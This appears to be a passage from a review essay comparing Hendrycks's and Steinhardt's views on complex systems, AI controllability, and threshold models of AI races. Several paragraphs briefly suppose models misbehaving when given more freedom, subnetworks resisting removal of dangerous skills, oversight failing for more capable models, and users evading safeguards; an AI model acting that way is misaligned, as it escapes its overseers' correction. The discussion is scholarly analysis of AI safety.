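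Hendrycks and Mazeika list redundancy among the principles of safe design because a spare component can take over when another fails. Steinhardt points out that redundancy also makes a system harder to change. If engineers removed the part of a network responsible for a dangerous skill, another part might still provide it. The two views are compatible if engineers want redundancy in their safeguards but not in the behaviour they are trying to remove.

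One commenter objected that Steinhardt's claim that "complex systems are hard to control" is partly circular. Hendrycks's definition has the same problem. The commenter added that most of Steinhardt's examples describe a single attempt at control, although governments can learn from a failure and try again. This is a strong objection, since Hendrycks's own examples of success, including the eradication of smallpox and the recovery of the ozone layer, took years of sustained effort. Neither he nor Steinhardt compares how often interventions succeed and fail, so their examples don't show how likely a new policy is to backfire.

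The same commenter noted that GPT-4 had written some of Steinhardt's examples, and took this as a sign that such systems are easy to control. This is weaker evidence than the commenter suggested, because a model that helps with a harmless essay may still misbehave when it has more freedom or more to gain. Another commenter was more pessimistic than Steinhardt and doubted that good oversight is possible once a model is far more capable than its overseers.

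Steinhardt also anticipated the objection that artificial neurons don't adapt to their surroundings as ants or companies do. He replied that groups of neurons might act like agents, much as a compulsion in a human brain can resist treatment. He added that the people around a model look for ways past its safeguards and change how they write when they use it. The second reply is more convincing, because anyone can observe users doing this, while the first rests on an analogy with the brain.

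### From a few players to many

Chapter 5 warns against explaining a system by its separate parts, but in Chapter 7 Hendrycks explains AI races and wars with two or three idealised players. He doesn't discuss how these approaches fit together. They conflict less than they seem to, since a game describes how players affect each other. But a payoff table fixes the players, their options and their preferences, all of which can change in a complex system. A small game also leaves out most of the differences between players, which can decide the outcome in a large group.

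Agent-based models could connect the two chapters. In such a model, researchers give many simulated agents rules to follow, let them interact, and observe what happens to the group. The experiments with shared lakes and with names already work this way, with language models in place of simple rules. For AI races, the rules could come from Chapter 7. In a Stag Hunt, for example, a company cuts corners only if it expects enough others to do so, and its payoffs determine how many are enough.

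The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much these thresholds matter, using the example of a riot. Suppose instead that there are 100 AI companies. One cuts corners whatever the others do, a second does so once one other company has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, which waits for 99. The first company sets off the second, the second sets off the third, and all 100 end up cutting corners. If the second company had waited for two others instead of one, only the first would have cut corners. The average company is almost the same in both cases, so modeling a game between two typical companies would not reveal the difference.

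This kind of model can also show where to intervene. In the original example, a regulator who stopped the second company from cutting corners would keep 99 companies from doing so, while one who stopped the sixtieth would keep only 41 from doing so. But suppose instead that two companies had each threshold, from 0 to 49. Stopping one of the two companies with a threshold of one would achieve almost nothing, because the other would still cut corners and lead the rest to follow, so 99 companies would end up cutting corners. Researchers would have to estimate real companies' thresholds before they could tell a regulator which case applies.
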